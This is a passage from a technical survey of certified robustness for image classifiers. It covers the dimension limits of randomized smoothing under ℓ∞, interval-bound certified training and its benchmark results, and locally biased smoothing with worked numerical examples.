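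For an ImageNet picture with ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.5, the bound requires a standard deviation of about 0.6, but Gaussian noise would need about 18, which is eighteen times the range from black to white. The constant 800 makes the bound loose, so it is a better guide to how the required noise grows with d than to the noise needed at any particular image size. Blum and colleagues conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is close to the best that smoothing can do for ℓ∞.

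Yang and colleagues object that this is only indirect evidence, because strong noise doesn't by itself prove that the smoothed classifier is useless. Their own theorem therefore includes a condition on accuracy. It covers any scheme that assigns a noise distribution to each picture, even a different one for every picture, and it makes two demands:

- *Robustness.* If any base classifier gives a class at least ½ + s of the votes at x, that class keeps at least half at every picture closer than ε.
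- *Accuracy.* For any two pictures at distance 1 or more, some base classifier gives a class vote shares that differ by at least h between them.

If s/h is below a fixed constant, the certifiable radius ε is at most K(s/h)^(1/4) / C₂, where K is a constant and C₂ depends only on the norm. C₂ is called the cotype-2 constant, and it measures how much random signs can shrink a sum of vectors. If d vectors each change a different pixel by 1, their sum has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 for any choice of signs, while the square root of the sum of their squared norms is √d, so C₂ is at least √d for ℓ∞. In ℓ2 the two quantities are equal, and C₂ is 1. The certifiable ℓ∞ radius therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, while the limit for ℓ2 doesn't depend on d. Gaussian noise attains both rates up to a constant.

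The theorem concerns two-class problems, but its limit also applies to current methods because they consider only the top two classes and bound each one separately. Yang and colleagues leave open whether a certificate that used all the classes together could do better.

*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound with explicit constants that also covers ℓ2. It holds for any continuous noise distribution that is symmetric about the origin, even if the noise is correlated across pixels. Let ρ be the radius of the ball that contains a share p_A/(1 − 5·10⁻⁷) of the noise vectors. The certified ℓ2 radius is then less than 5ρ/√d. When the noise is equally strong in every direction, Wu and colleagues also bound the ℓ∞ radius by 5ρ/d. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains that the tiny correction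 to p_A comes from a margin for estimation error.

The ℓ2 bound is less restrictive than it looks, because it shrinks with d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, which would mean adding less noise to each pixel of a larger image. Gaussian noise vectors have a length of about σ√d, so the bound is about 5σ in ℓ2 and 5σ/√d in ℓ∞. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25 and a unanimous vote, the ℓ∞ bound is about 6.0/255, not far above the 4.4/255 that Gaussian smoothing certifies.

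### Can larger pictures tolerate more noise?

All these limits are proportional to σ or assume something about accuracy. If σ could grow in proportion to √d without harming accuracy, the ℓ∞ radius would not shrink.

For ℓ∞, Yang and colleagues' accuracy condition is stricter than it first appears, although they call it very mild because any classifier may be the one that tells the two pictures apart. Two photographs that differ in one pixel value, black in one and white in the other, are at ℓ∞ distance 1. No image classifier needs to distinguish them, yet the condition excludes noise that hides the difference. Noise with σ proportional to √d would hide it, but an all-black picture would still be easy to tell from an all-white one.

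Suppose someone enlarges a 32-by-32 picture to 224 by 224 by repeating each pixel in a 7-by-7 block. A classifier can average the 49 noisy values in each block, which reduces the noise by a factor of seven. It can therefore tolerate seven times as much noise, and its ℓ2 radius grows sevenfold. The ℓ∞ radius is unchanged because √d also grows sevenfold.

Higher-resolution photographs contain more detail, and classifiers use some of it. To match the 4.4/255 ceiling of CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, an ImageNet classifier would have to tolerate σ = 1.75. Raising σ from 0.25 to 1 already cut the accuracy of Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier from 67% to 44%. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) also notes that certified ℓ2 radii have not grown on datasets with larger images, which leaves the ℓ∞ radii small. The 1/√d loss therefore follows partly from a theorem and partly from how much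 noise networks have been observed to tolerate. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues find that training on noisy images partly relieves the limitation in practice.

### Attempts to certify more with noise

The theorems apply to certificates based on vote shares alone, so one remedy is to use other statistics of the base classifier's output as well. Yang and colleagues point to a "full-information" method by Dvijotham and co-authors that computes many such statistics. It gives larger radii but is about 100 times slower.

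Double sampling needs one extra measurement, a second vote under a different noise distribution. Suppose A gets 90% of the votes with σ = 0.5. The usual certificate has to allow for a flat decision boundary at distance 0.64. With that boundary, A would get 99.5% of the votes at σ = 0.25. If A actually gets 99.99%, double sampling can rule out that boundary and certify a larger radius.

The double-sampling certificate has an ℓ2 radius that grows with √d, which would cancel the loss in converting to ℓ∞. This growth relies on assumptions about how reliably the base classifier handles noisy copies, which ordinary smoothing doesn't require. The survey *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) describes double sampling as the only approach so far with both proofs and a possible solution to the dimension problem. The survey also discusses reducing the dimension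 before smoothing, on the hypothesis that natural images occupy only a small part of pixel space.

The adaptive randomized smoothing of Lyu and colleagues reduces the number of pixels that matter. It adds noise to the whole picture, uses the noisy version to decide which pixels to keep, then hides the rest and adds fresh noise before classifying. On k visible pixels, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can make a change of ℓ2 length at most ε√k, compared with ε√d on the whole picture. If the two steps use noise levels σ₁ and σ₂, the certificate is the same as for a single noise level σ with

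1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + (k/d)/σ₂².

For example, suppose the target is σ = 0.5 and the mask keeps a tenth of the pixels. With σ₁ = 0.71, the second step needs only σ₂ = 0.22, so the classifier receives a much cleaner image. The first step still has to protect all d pixels, and the dependence on √d remains.

The method improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 1 to 1.6 percentage points over ordinary smoothing. Clean accuracy rose by 1 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and face-image benchmarks that Lyu and colleagues designed to test adaptation. The benefit depends on how much of the image the classifier can ignore without losing accuracy.

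*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reports ℓ∞ curves for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but its method doesn't avoid the limit. It computes p_A differently and then uses the radius calculation of Yang and colleagues, so its ℓ∞ radii still shrink as dimension grows. The paper attributes its small ℓ∞ radii to this theoretical limitation.

A more serious problem is how the method estimates p_A. It approximates the network by a linear function near the clean picture, estimates how noise would spread the network's scores, and draws samples from a simple distribution fitted to that estimate, rather than classifying noisy pictures. The confidence bound accounts for the error from sampling the fitted distribution but not for any difference between that distribution and the real network's scores under noise.

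That difference can be very large. For a network not trained on noisy pictures, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 classified 8.4% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, while the Laplace-bridged version classified 85.4% correctly. If the first figure reflects how such a network classifies noisy copies, the second cannot be the accuracy of the same smoothed classifier. The paper's error theorem assumes that the scores vary little, and the certificate doesn't subtract the error from p_A. The paper's curves therefore describe the approximation and don't guarantee anything about the smoothed network.

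### Methods that certify ℓ∞ directly

Interval bound propagation (IBP), the range-based method that Jiang and colleagues used, needs no conversion from ℓ2. If a linear layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constants added. A ReLU unit replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

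The ranges are always valid but can be far too wide. If two units both compute x₁ − x₂, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives it a range from −0.4 to 0.4 because it treats the units as varying independently. These errors build up from layer to layer. The original IBP training method therefore penalises the worst loss that a network's ranges allow, which keeps the ranges narrow but lowers clean accuracy.

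Newer methods combine this pessimistic loss with the optimistic loss from an attack. SABR propagates a smaller box placed around an adversarial example, and MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. A separate program called a verifier then certifies the trained network. It uses tighter bounds than IBP and splits difficult cases into smaller ones, an approach called branch and bound. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with network size.

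Two papers from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already been adversarially trained. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the certifiable network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains the certifiable network to give the teacher's output probabilities even on attacked images.

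The teachers resist attacks well but are almost impossible to certify. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma's teacher kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images. The network trained from it kept 70.7% accuracy under the same attack, and the verifier certified 64.4% of the same images.

SortNet instead builds an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1 into its architecture. The certified radius is then half the margin, so a radius of 8/255 requires the top score to lead by more than 16/255. Certification takes one run of the network, without noise or search.

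Melis and colleagues collected the following results. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist | **81.6%** / 64.6% | **55.1%** / 35.5% | **43.8%** / 27.9% |
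| AD-CERT | 79.2% / **65.1%** | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / **28.2%** |
| SortNet | 67.7% / 56.9% | 54.8% / **40.4%** | 25.7% / 18.2% |

At the two smaller budgets, the newer methods clearly improve on IBP. At 8/255, all five methods for ReLU networks certify between 35.3% and 35.8%, and SortNet leads by more than four points. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have a fundamental limitation at this budget.

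It is unclear which of the two teacher-based methods certifies more images. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist in their own setup, it certified 59.8% at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with 65.2% for AD-CERT. De Palma's six runs of CC-Dist averaged 64.4%. Melis and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to the choice of teacher and accept that further tuning might narrow it.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, find that such doubts apply to the whole field. Each method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, and most papers report only one choice of settings. Kaulen and colleagues used an automatic search to find the best combinations of the two accuracies that each method can reach. Many published configurations were poorly tuned, and recent progress was smaller than it had seemed, especially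 at larger budgets. No method was best throughout. SABR generally did better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP at high certified accuracy.

### Where smoothing keeps an advantage

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the direct methods do better than smoothing. In Hong and colleagues' comparison, the best method before their own certified 23% at an ℓ2 radius of 2.25, which would cover an infinity-norm radius of about 10/255. That is well below SortNet's 40.4% at 8/255, although the budgets differ slightly. At 2/255, Salman and co-authors certified 68%, slightly above the best figure in the table, and their clean accuracy was also higher. But they used extra training images, and most of the networks in the table are small, with seven layers. Smoothing is therefore competitive at 2/255, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the certification method.

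Smoothing has a clearer advantage on large photographs. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, the largest images in De Palma's experiments, CC-Dist had 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy at 1/255. On full-size ImageNet images, ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.5 had 56.5% clean accuracy and 34.6% certified accuracy at 0.66/255. Cohen and colleagues' classifier, smoothed with σ = 1, had 12% certified accuracy at just under 2/255. The test sets and budgets differ, but the gap in clean accuracy is large.

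Smoothing only has to run the network, whatever its size or architecture, while branch and bound has to analyze the network's individual units. De Palma allowed the verifier up to 600 seconds per image on networks trained to be easy to certify. Melis and colleagues could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds on their adversarially trained teachers. However, the direct certificates are deterministic, while a smoothing certificate can be wrong with a small probability, usually set at 0.1%.

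Smoothing also remains a natural choice against an ℓ2 attacker, because the certificate loses nothing in conversion between norms. The ℓ∞ limits apply to methods that rely on random noise and vote shares, so they don't cover Anderson and Sojoudi's locally biased smoothing, which can use a deterministic shift.

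## How does biased smoothing work, and where do the norm and the bias level enter?

Locally biased smoothing shifts each picture toward the class that similar training pictures suggest, then classifies it. The bias level α is the maximum size of the shift, measured in the chosen norm. Anderson and Sojoudi developed the method for two classes, +1 and −1, and a single score g(x) whose sign gives the predicted class. Their smoothed classifier averages the score over noisy copies of the picture instead of counting votes. They derived the shift by analyzing the limits of ordinary smoothing.

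### Two limits of ordinary smoothing

Ordinary smoothing uses the same noise distribution for every picture, so it cannot make a score steeper. Suppose the score function g has Lipschitz constant L. If we add the same noise vector z to two pictures x and x′, the scores g(x + z) and g(x′ + z) differ by at most L‖x − x′‖. This bound holds for every z, so it also holds for the averages over z. The smoothed score therefore also has Lipschitz constant L in the same norm.

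A flatter score has a smaller Lipschitz constant, which enlarges the certified radius if the margin stays the same. But a flatter score becomes a problem when a class occupies a narrow region. Suppose a classifier labels a number A if it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and B otherwise. At the centre of A's interval, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 leaves 68% of the noisy copies inside. With σ = 1, only 38% stay inside, so the smoothed classifier outputs B everywhere.

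Anderson and Sojoudi argue that ordinary smoothing treats smoothness as a substitute for robustness. At the extreme, a constant classifier would be best, since no attacker can change its answer. They cite Mądry and colleagues, who argue instead that a classifier often needs a complicated boundary to be both accurate and robust.

The other limit applies to noise with mean zero. For a linear score g(x) = aᵀx + b, the average over noisy copies is

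g(x) + aᵀm,

where m is the mean of the noise. If m is zero, smoothing returns the original score. This remains true even if the noise distribution varies from picture to picture.

Cohen and colleagues prove a matching result for votes. Gaussian smoothing leaves a two-class linear classifier unchanged, and the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Voting requires symmetric noise to leave the classifier unchanged, while averaging requires only noise with mean zero. For example, noise that equals 3 a quarter of the time and −1 otherwise has mean zero. If the score is x and x = 0.5, three-quarters of the noisy copies have a negative score, so the vote picks the wrong class, even though the average score is still 0.5.

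Averaging therefore moves a linear boundary only if the noise is biased. To give both classes more room, the bias has to depend on the picture. If every picture gets the same shift m, every score changes by the constant aᵀm, so the boundary moves parallel to itself and one class gains room while the other loses it.

### The best shift for a linear score

Suppose that the true class of x is +1. A higher score moves x further from the boundary, so the best shift is the one that maximises aᵀm. Without a limit on m the score could rise forever, so Anderson and Sojoudi require ‖m‖ ≤ α. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest possible increase is then α‖a‖∗. If the true class is −1, the best shift lowers the score by the same amount. Writing y(x) for the true class, +1 or −1, the smoothed score is

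g̃(x) = g(x) + α · y(x) · ‖a‖∗.

For the four-pixel score from earlier, with a = (3, −1, 1, 1) and g(x) = 1.2, a bias level of 0.1 has these effects when the true class is +1:

| Norm that limits the shift | Best shift | Increase in the score | Smoothed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| ℓ2 | (0.087, −0.029, 0.029, 0.029) | 0.346 | 1.546 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.3 | 1.5 |

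Each shift points in exactly the opposite direction to the attacker's shortest perturbation in the same norm.

The formula needs no sampling. Only the mean m of the noise affects a linear score, so a single evaluation at x + m gives the same result as averaging over any noise with that mean. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) describes the method as "no longer randomized", despite its name. Because nothing is sampled, the certificate has no failure probability.

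### The nearest-neighbour oracle

The formula contains the true class of x, which is what the classifier is supposed to find. Anderson and Sojoudi call y the direction oracle, because it determines which way the boundary moves. In practice they replace it with an approximation ŷ, based on a set of stored training examples with known classes:

1. Find the stored example closest to x in Euclidean distance. Call it xᵢ.
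2. Use the class of xᵢ, +1 or −1, as ŷ(x).
3. Compute g̃(x) = g(x) + α · ŷ(x) · ‖a‖∗ and return its sign.

The label of the nearest example is itself a prediction, but it doesn't always determine the smoothed classifier's output. For a linear score, the correction α‖a‖∗ outweighs g(x) only if x is closer than α to the original boundary. The smoothed classifier therefore gives the oracle's label within that band and the base classifier's label outside it. Inside the band, the new boundary can bend to follow the places where the oracle's label changes, so the smoothed classifier may be less smooth than the base classifier.

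Anderson and Sojoudi want an oracle that moves the boundary to a good place, and they note that the most accurate classifier need not do this best. They give several reasons for using the nearest neighbour. It returns the correct class for every stored example. Robustness is a local property, so nearby data should be informative. Earlier research also found nearest-neighbour classifiers to be accurate and certifiably robust when the classes are reasonably well separated. Finally, this oracle gives a certificate with an explicit formula.

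The drawback is that the system must store the examples and search them for every prediction. In *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) later use a robust neural network as the oracle. They write γ for the bias level and interpret it as the amount of trust placed in the oracle.

### The certificate for a linear classifier

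The prediction at x cannot change if the perturbation is shorter than each of two distances, which we call the boundary radius and the neighbour radius.

The boundary radius is

|g̃(x)| / ‖a‖∗,

the distance from x to the moved boundary. If the oracle agrees with the base classifier, this equals the original radius plus α. If they disagree, it is the difference between the original radius and α. In the four-pixel example with α = 0.1, the boundary radius in ℓ∞ is 0.3 if the oracle agrees and 0.1 if it doesn't, compared with 0.2 before smoothing.

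The neighbour radius is the smallest value of

(‖x − xⱼ‖₂² − ‖x − xᵢ‖₂²) / (2‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖∗)

over all stored examples xⱼ whose class differs from that of the nearest example xᵢ. It guarantees that the oracle keeps its label. The numerator before division compares two squared distances, and it reaches zero when x is equally far from xᵢ and xⱼ. When the picture moves by δ, the terms in ‖δ‖₂² cancel, and the difference changes by exactly 2(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀδ. It is therefore a linear score with weights 2(xᵢ − xⱼ), and the formula is the usual distance from a point to a linear boundary.

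*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the same formula for classifiers that compare a picture with a small set of learned examples, called prototypes. The points at equal Euclidean distance from two prototypes form a flat boundary, and the dual norm gives the distance to it in whichever norm limits the attacker.

This is also why the oracle can use Euclidean distance even if the threat model uses ℓ∞. Voráček and Hein show that if a nearest-prototype classifier uses Euclidean distance, a program can find in polynomial time the exact smallest perturbation that changes its answer, for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attackers. If the classifier uses ℓ∞ distance instead, the exact problem is NP-hard for all three attackers, so no efficient general method is known.

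The certificate needs the neighbour radius because the shift depends on the picture, and input-dependent noise can invalidate a smoothing guarantee, as Hong and colleagues also warn. In locally biased smoothing of a linear score, the shift depends on the picture only through the oracle's label, which is constant inside the neighbour radius. Every picture there therefore receives the same shift, and a perturbation δ changes the smoothed score by aᵀδ, as it does the original score. The nearest stored example may change as long as the new one has the same class.

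*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) proves a similar condition for Gaussian noise. The noise level may vary between pictures, as long as it stays constant within each certified region.

### A worked example in which the certificate shrinks

To work out both radii for the four-pixel score, we measure pixel values relative to the picture, so that x = (0, 0, 0, 0) and g(x) = 1.2. We assume that the nearest stored example is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and has the predicted class, +1, and that the only stored example of the other class is (−0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3).

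The squared Euclidean distances are 4 · 0.1² = 0.04 and 4 · 0.3² = 0.36, which differ by 0.32. The two examples differ by 0.4 in every pixel, so xᵢ − xⱼ has an ℓ1 norm of 1.6. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, the neighbour radius is

0.32 / (2 · 1.6) = 0.1.

With α = 0.1, the three norms give the following results:

| Norm | Radius before smoothing | Boundary radius | Neighbour radius | Certified radius |
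|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2 | 0.346 | 0.446 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Smoothing moves the boundary 0.1 further away in each norm, but the ℓ∞ certificate falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The ℓ2 certificate also falls, and the ℓ1 certificate doesn't change. This happens even though the base classifier and the oracle agree on the picture's class.

Robustness in ℓ∞ does drop, but by less than the drop in the certificate. Lowering every pixel by slightly more than 0.1 makes the opposing example the nearest one. The original score is then about 0.8, and the oracle's correction reduces it by 0.6, so the answer is still +1. To change the answer, the attacker has to both lower the original score below 0.6 and make the opposing example the nearest one. The smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that reaches the edge of both conditions is (−0.125, −0.025, −0.125, −0.125). The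 true radius is therefore 0.125, more than the certified 0.1 but less than the 0.2 that the classifier had without smoothing.

A more distant opposing example would reverse the result. If it were at −0.7 in every pixel instead of −0.3, the neighbour radius would be 0.3 in ℓ∞, and the certificate would rise from 0.2 to 0.3.

Anderson and Sojoudi acknowledge that the radius can fall when an example of another class is close by or when the oracle disagrees with the base classifier. They call the pictures where this happens "sacrificial points", and argue that they must exist because no method can move the boundary away from every picture at once. Their shift is the best one for raising the score at x, but it doesn't maximise the certified radius, which also depends on where the oracle changes its label.

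The neighbour radius is also larger in some cases than the one the formula gives. An opposing example becomes the nearest one only when the picture is closer to it than to every stored example of the current class, but the formula uses just one of those, xᵢ. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (2019) instead takes, for each opposing example, the largest distance obtained with any example of the current class. Suppose the store also contains an example of class +1 at −0.15 in every pixel. It is further from x than xᵢ is, but it lies between x and the opposing example. Using it in the formula gives an ℓ∞ certificate of 0.27 / (2 · 0.6) = 0.225, slightly above the original radius.

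Voráček and Hein get another improvement by ruling out perturbations that push a pixel below 0 or above 1.

### The neighbour radius on larger images

Without noise, the √d loss that affects Gaussian smoothing against ℓ∞ attackers no longer applies to the boundary radius. This radius rises by α in any norm when the labels agree, but the neighbour radius still depends heavily on the norm.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture is at a Euclidean distance of 10 from its nearest stored example and 10.5 from the nearest example of the other class. Suppose also that the two examples are 14 apart in ℓ2 and differ by an average of 0.2 per brightness value, so their ℓ1 distance is about 614. The squared distances from the picture differ by 10.25, so the neighbour radius is 10.25 / 28 = 0.37 in ℓ2 and 10.25 / 1,229 = 0.0083 in ℓ∞, or about 2.1/255. The certificate could not reach the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255,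 even though the opposing example is 5% further away.

These distances are invented, and real ones depend on the data and how many examples the system stores. Pictures that lie much closer to their own class would have larger radii. But the calculation shows that a deterministic shift can avoid one high-dimensional difficulty and still give a small ℓ∞ certificate.

### The version for neural networks

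For a network, the gradient ∇g(x) takes the place of the fixed weights a. If the shift m is small,

g(x + m) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)ᵀm.

Anderson and Sojoudi define the smoothed score with this approximation instead of the true average. Repeating the argument for the best shift gives

g̃(x) = g(x) + α · ŷ(x) · ‖∇g(x)‖∗.

This takes one evaluation of the network, one gradient and one search through the stored examples. The result is generally only an approximation of the shifted picture's score, because the network may be nonlinear between x and x + m.

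The certificate needs a limit on this curvature. It assumes that the gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant K and all pictures x and x′,

‖∇g(x) − ∇g(x′)‖∗ ≤ K‖x − x′‖.

Anderson and Sojoudi write L for this constant, but K avoids confusion with the Lipschitz constant of the score itself. Anderson (2024), in *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, gives the full proof, which bounds how far the smoothed score can move under a perturbation of norm r. As long as the oracle's label stays the same, the change has three parts:

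- The slope at x changes the score by at most ‖∇g(x)‖∗ · r.
- The slope may differ elsewhere along the path, which adds at most K · r².
- The correction depends on the size of the gradient, which also changes, adding at most αK · r.

The sign of g̃ cannot change while the total is below |g̃(x)|. Solving the quadratic equation for r gives the network's version of the boundary radius:

r = (√(B² + 4K|g̃(x)|) − B) / (2K), where B = ‖∇g(x)‖∗ + αK.

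The certified radius is the smaller of this value and the neighbour radius. The neighbour radius has the same formula as before, since it depends only on the picture and the stored examples. For a linear score, K can be made as small as we like, so r approaches |g̃(x)| / ‖a‖∗, the linear boundary radius.

Suppose that a network has the same score and gradient at x as the four-pixel example, with an ℓ∞ threat model and an oracle that agrees with the network. The formula then gives these boundary radii:

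| Curvature constant K | Without a shift (α = 0) | With α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.200 |
| 100 | 0.084 | 0.076 |

With K = 10, the shift increases the radius by less than half as much as it does for a linear score. With K = 100, the shift reduces the radius, because the correction might change so quickly that the loss assumed in the proof is larger than what the shift adds.

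The bound is somewhat loose because the slope can change only a little near the start of the straight path from x to x + δ. Integrating along the path accounts for this and halves the K · r² term. In the middle row of the table, this increases the with-shift radius from 0.200 to 0.222.

### Finding the curvature constant

K also depends on the norm. For an ℓ∞ attacker, K relates the ℓ1 size of a change in the gradient to the ℓ∞ size of a change in the picture. By the conversion inequalities, this K can be up to d times the constant for ℓ2, or 3,072 times on CIFAR-10.

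Anderson and Sojoudi also allow a local constant, which is sharper but harder to compute. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses an "anchored" constant, which covers only pairs that include a fixed point x, rather than every pair of points. For one example function, the anchored Lipschitz constant at a chosen point is below 0.582, while the global constant is 1. The proof for locally biased smoothing compares other gradients only with the gradient at x, so an anchored constant for the gradient would be enough.

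ReLU networks don't satisfy the assumption. The slope of max(0, x) jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, so no finite K works. A smooth activation function avoids this problem, although K may still be large.

Anderson and Sojoudi's theorem provides no certificate for the network they tested on handwritten digits, because the network uses ReLU units. They report only its accuracy with and without attacks. They computed certified radii for a linear classifier on artificial data.

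A ReLU network can still get a weaker guarantee. If the base classifier and the oracle both output +1 at a picture, the smoothed score there is positive whatever the gradient is. So if another method certifies the base network within a radius around x, and the oracle's output matches the network's at x, the smoothed output cannot change within the smaller of that radius and the neighbour radius. This guarantee needs no curvature constant, but its radius can never exceed the one certified for the base network.

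### A gradient-sign step toward the oracle's class

With the ℓ∞ norm, the correction has a familiar interpretation. The dual norm is ℓ1, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient is its inner product with its own signs:

‖∇g(x)‖₁ = ∇g(x)ᵀ sign(∇g(x)).

Substituting this into the smoothed score and reading the linear approximation backwards gives

g̃(x) ≈ g(x + α · ŷ(x) · sign(∇g(x))).

The right-hand side is the score after a step of size α in every pixel where the gradient is nonzero. The step follows the gradient's signs and raises the score if the oracle's label is +1, and goes against them and lowers the score if the label is −1.

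This is the step the fast gradient sign method would take to maximise ŷ(x) · g(x) with the label held fixed. Because the step favours the oracle's class instead of attacking it, Anderson and Sojoudi call their method a preemptive "anti-attack".

For a linear classifier, the anti-attack partly cancels the attack if the oracle's label is still correct. In the four-pixel example, an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.25 lowers the score by 1.5, from 1.2 to −0.3. If the oracle still returns +1, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.6, which raises the score to 0.3 and makes the answer correct again. If the attack has changed the oracle's label, the shift adds to the attack and lowers the score to −0.9.

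With a network, neither step is certain to work. Anderson and colleagues note that a gradient attack can lower the network's confidence in the correct class without changing its answer. The anti-attack relies on the same approximation, so for a large α the network's score at the shifted picture can differ considerably from g̃(x).

### The choices left to the user

Anderson and Sojoudi advise taking the norm from the threat model, since the certified radius is measured in the chosen norm. They give no formula for the bias level α, but test its effect experimentally.

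For a linear score, the norm used to limit the shift affects the classifier only through the scale of α. In the four-pixel example, an ℓ∞ bias level of 0.1 and an ℓ2 bias level of 0.173 both add 0.6 to the score. Since the weights are the same for every picture, the two settings produce identical classifiers. A defender could use either one and still calculate the classifier's radius in any norm by using the dual of that norm in the denominators.

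This equivalence does not hold for networks, because the gradient varies from picture to picture. Suppose the gradient is (2, 0, 0, 0) at one picture and (1, 1, 1, 1) at another. Both gradients have an ℓ2 norm of 2, so under an ℓ2 limit both scores receive a correction of 2α. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the correction is 2α for the first picture and 4α for the second. To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attacker can also change the second score twice as much, because every pixel affects it. Matching the norm to the threat model therefore gives the largest corrections to the scores that the attacker can change most.

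Setting α equal to the attacker's budget ε adds ε to the boundary radius of a linear classifier when the oracle agrees. The neighbour radius doesn't depend on α, so in the worked example no bias level can raise the ℓ∞ certificate above 0.1 unless the stored examples change.

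## What does raising the bias level do?

Raising α gives the direction oracle's label more weight in the smoothed score. At α = 0 the base classifier determines every prediction, and at a very large α the nearest stored example determines nearly all of them. Raising α also changes the certified radii, but does not always increase them.

### The same α in different norms

Because the bias level α is a length, setting it to 0.1 changes the four-pixel score by 0.6 under ℓ∞ but by 0.346 under ℓ2. Switching from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ without retuning α makes the correction 1.73 times stronger.

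That factor is the ratio of the gradient's ℓ1 norm to its ℓ2 norm, which ranges from 1 to √d. It can reach 28 on MNIST, where d = 784, and 55 on CIFAR-10. For a network, the ratio varies from image to image, so no single conversion exists. The defender has to fix the norm before tuning α.

### Raising α for a linear classifier

Let r₀ = |g(x)| / ‖a‖∗ be the certified radius before smoothing. If the oracle and the base classifier agree, the boundary radius is r₀ + α. If they disagree, it is r₀ − α until α reaches r₀, where the smoothed classifier switches to the oracle's label, and α − r₀ after that.

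In the four-pixel example, r₀ is 0.2 under ℓ∞. If the oracle disagrees, the boundary radius falls to zero at α = 0.2. At α = 0.3 the radius is 0.1, but it now applies to the opposite answer.

The neighbour radius caps the certificate at every α. When the labels agree, the certificate stops growing once α equals the neighbour radius minus r₀. For a picture with a neighbour radius of 0.3 and an r₀ of 0.2, the certificate reaches its maximum of 0.3 at α = 0.1.

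At small bias levels the cap is too strict. The oracle's label matters only within a distance α of the original boundary, so no perturbation shorter than r₀ − α can change the answer, where r₀ is the picture's original radius. This holds wherever the stored examples lie. In the earlier worked example, the theorem certifies a radius of only 0.1, but this argument gives 0.15 at α = 0.05.

The following table shows when the smoothed classifier is both correct and certified for a budget ε, assuming the neighbour radius is at least ε.

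| Base classifier | Oracle | Correct and certified at ε if |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | α ≥ ε − r₀ |
| Right | Wrong | α ≤ r₀ − ε |
| Wrong | Right | α ≥ r₀ + ε |
| Wrong | Wrong | Never |

When the base classifier and the oracle are both right, α = ε is always enough. Raising α above ε helps only where the oracle corrects a mistake of the base classifier, and it hurts where the base classifier is right and the oracle is wrong.

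Suppose ε = 0.1 and there are 100 pictures:

- On 55 pictures both are right and r₀ = 0.3.
- On 15 both are right and r₀ = 0.05.
- On 15 only the base classifier is right, with r₀ = 0.25.
- On 10 only the oracle is right, with r₀ = 0.05.
- On 5 both are wrong.

| α | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 70% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 80% |

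Certified accuracy peaks at a moderate α. By α = 0.4, the prediction always matches the oracle's, so clean accuracy has fallen to the oracle's 80%.

Raising α improves clean accuracy as long as the oracle is right more often than the base classifier on the pictures newly handed over to the oracle. These pictures lie about α from the original boundary. A base classifier tends to make mistakes close to the boundary, so the first increases in α are the most likely to help.

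### Raising α for a network

For a network, write G for the dual norm of the gradient at x and K for the curvature constant, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. If the oracle agrees with the network, the boundary radius r is the solution of

K r² + (G + αK) r = |g(x)| + αG.

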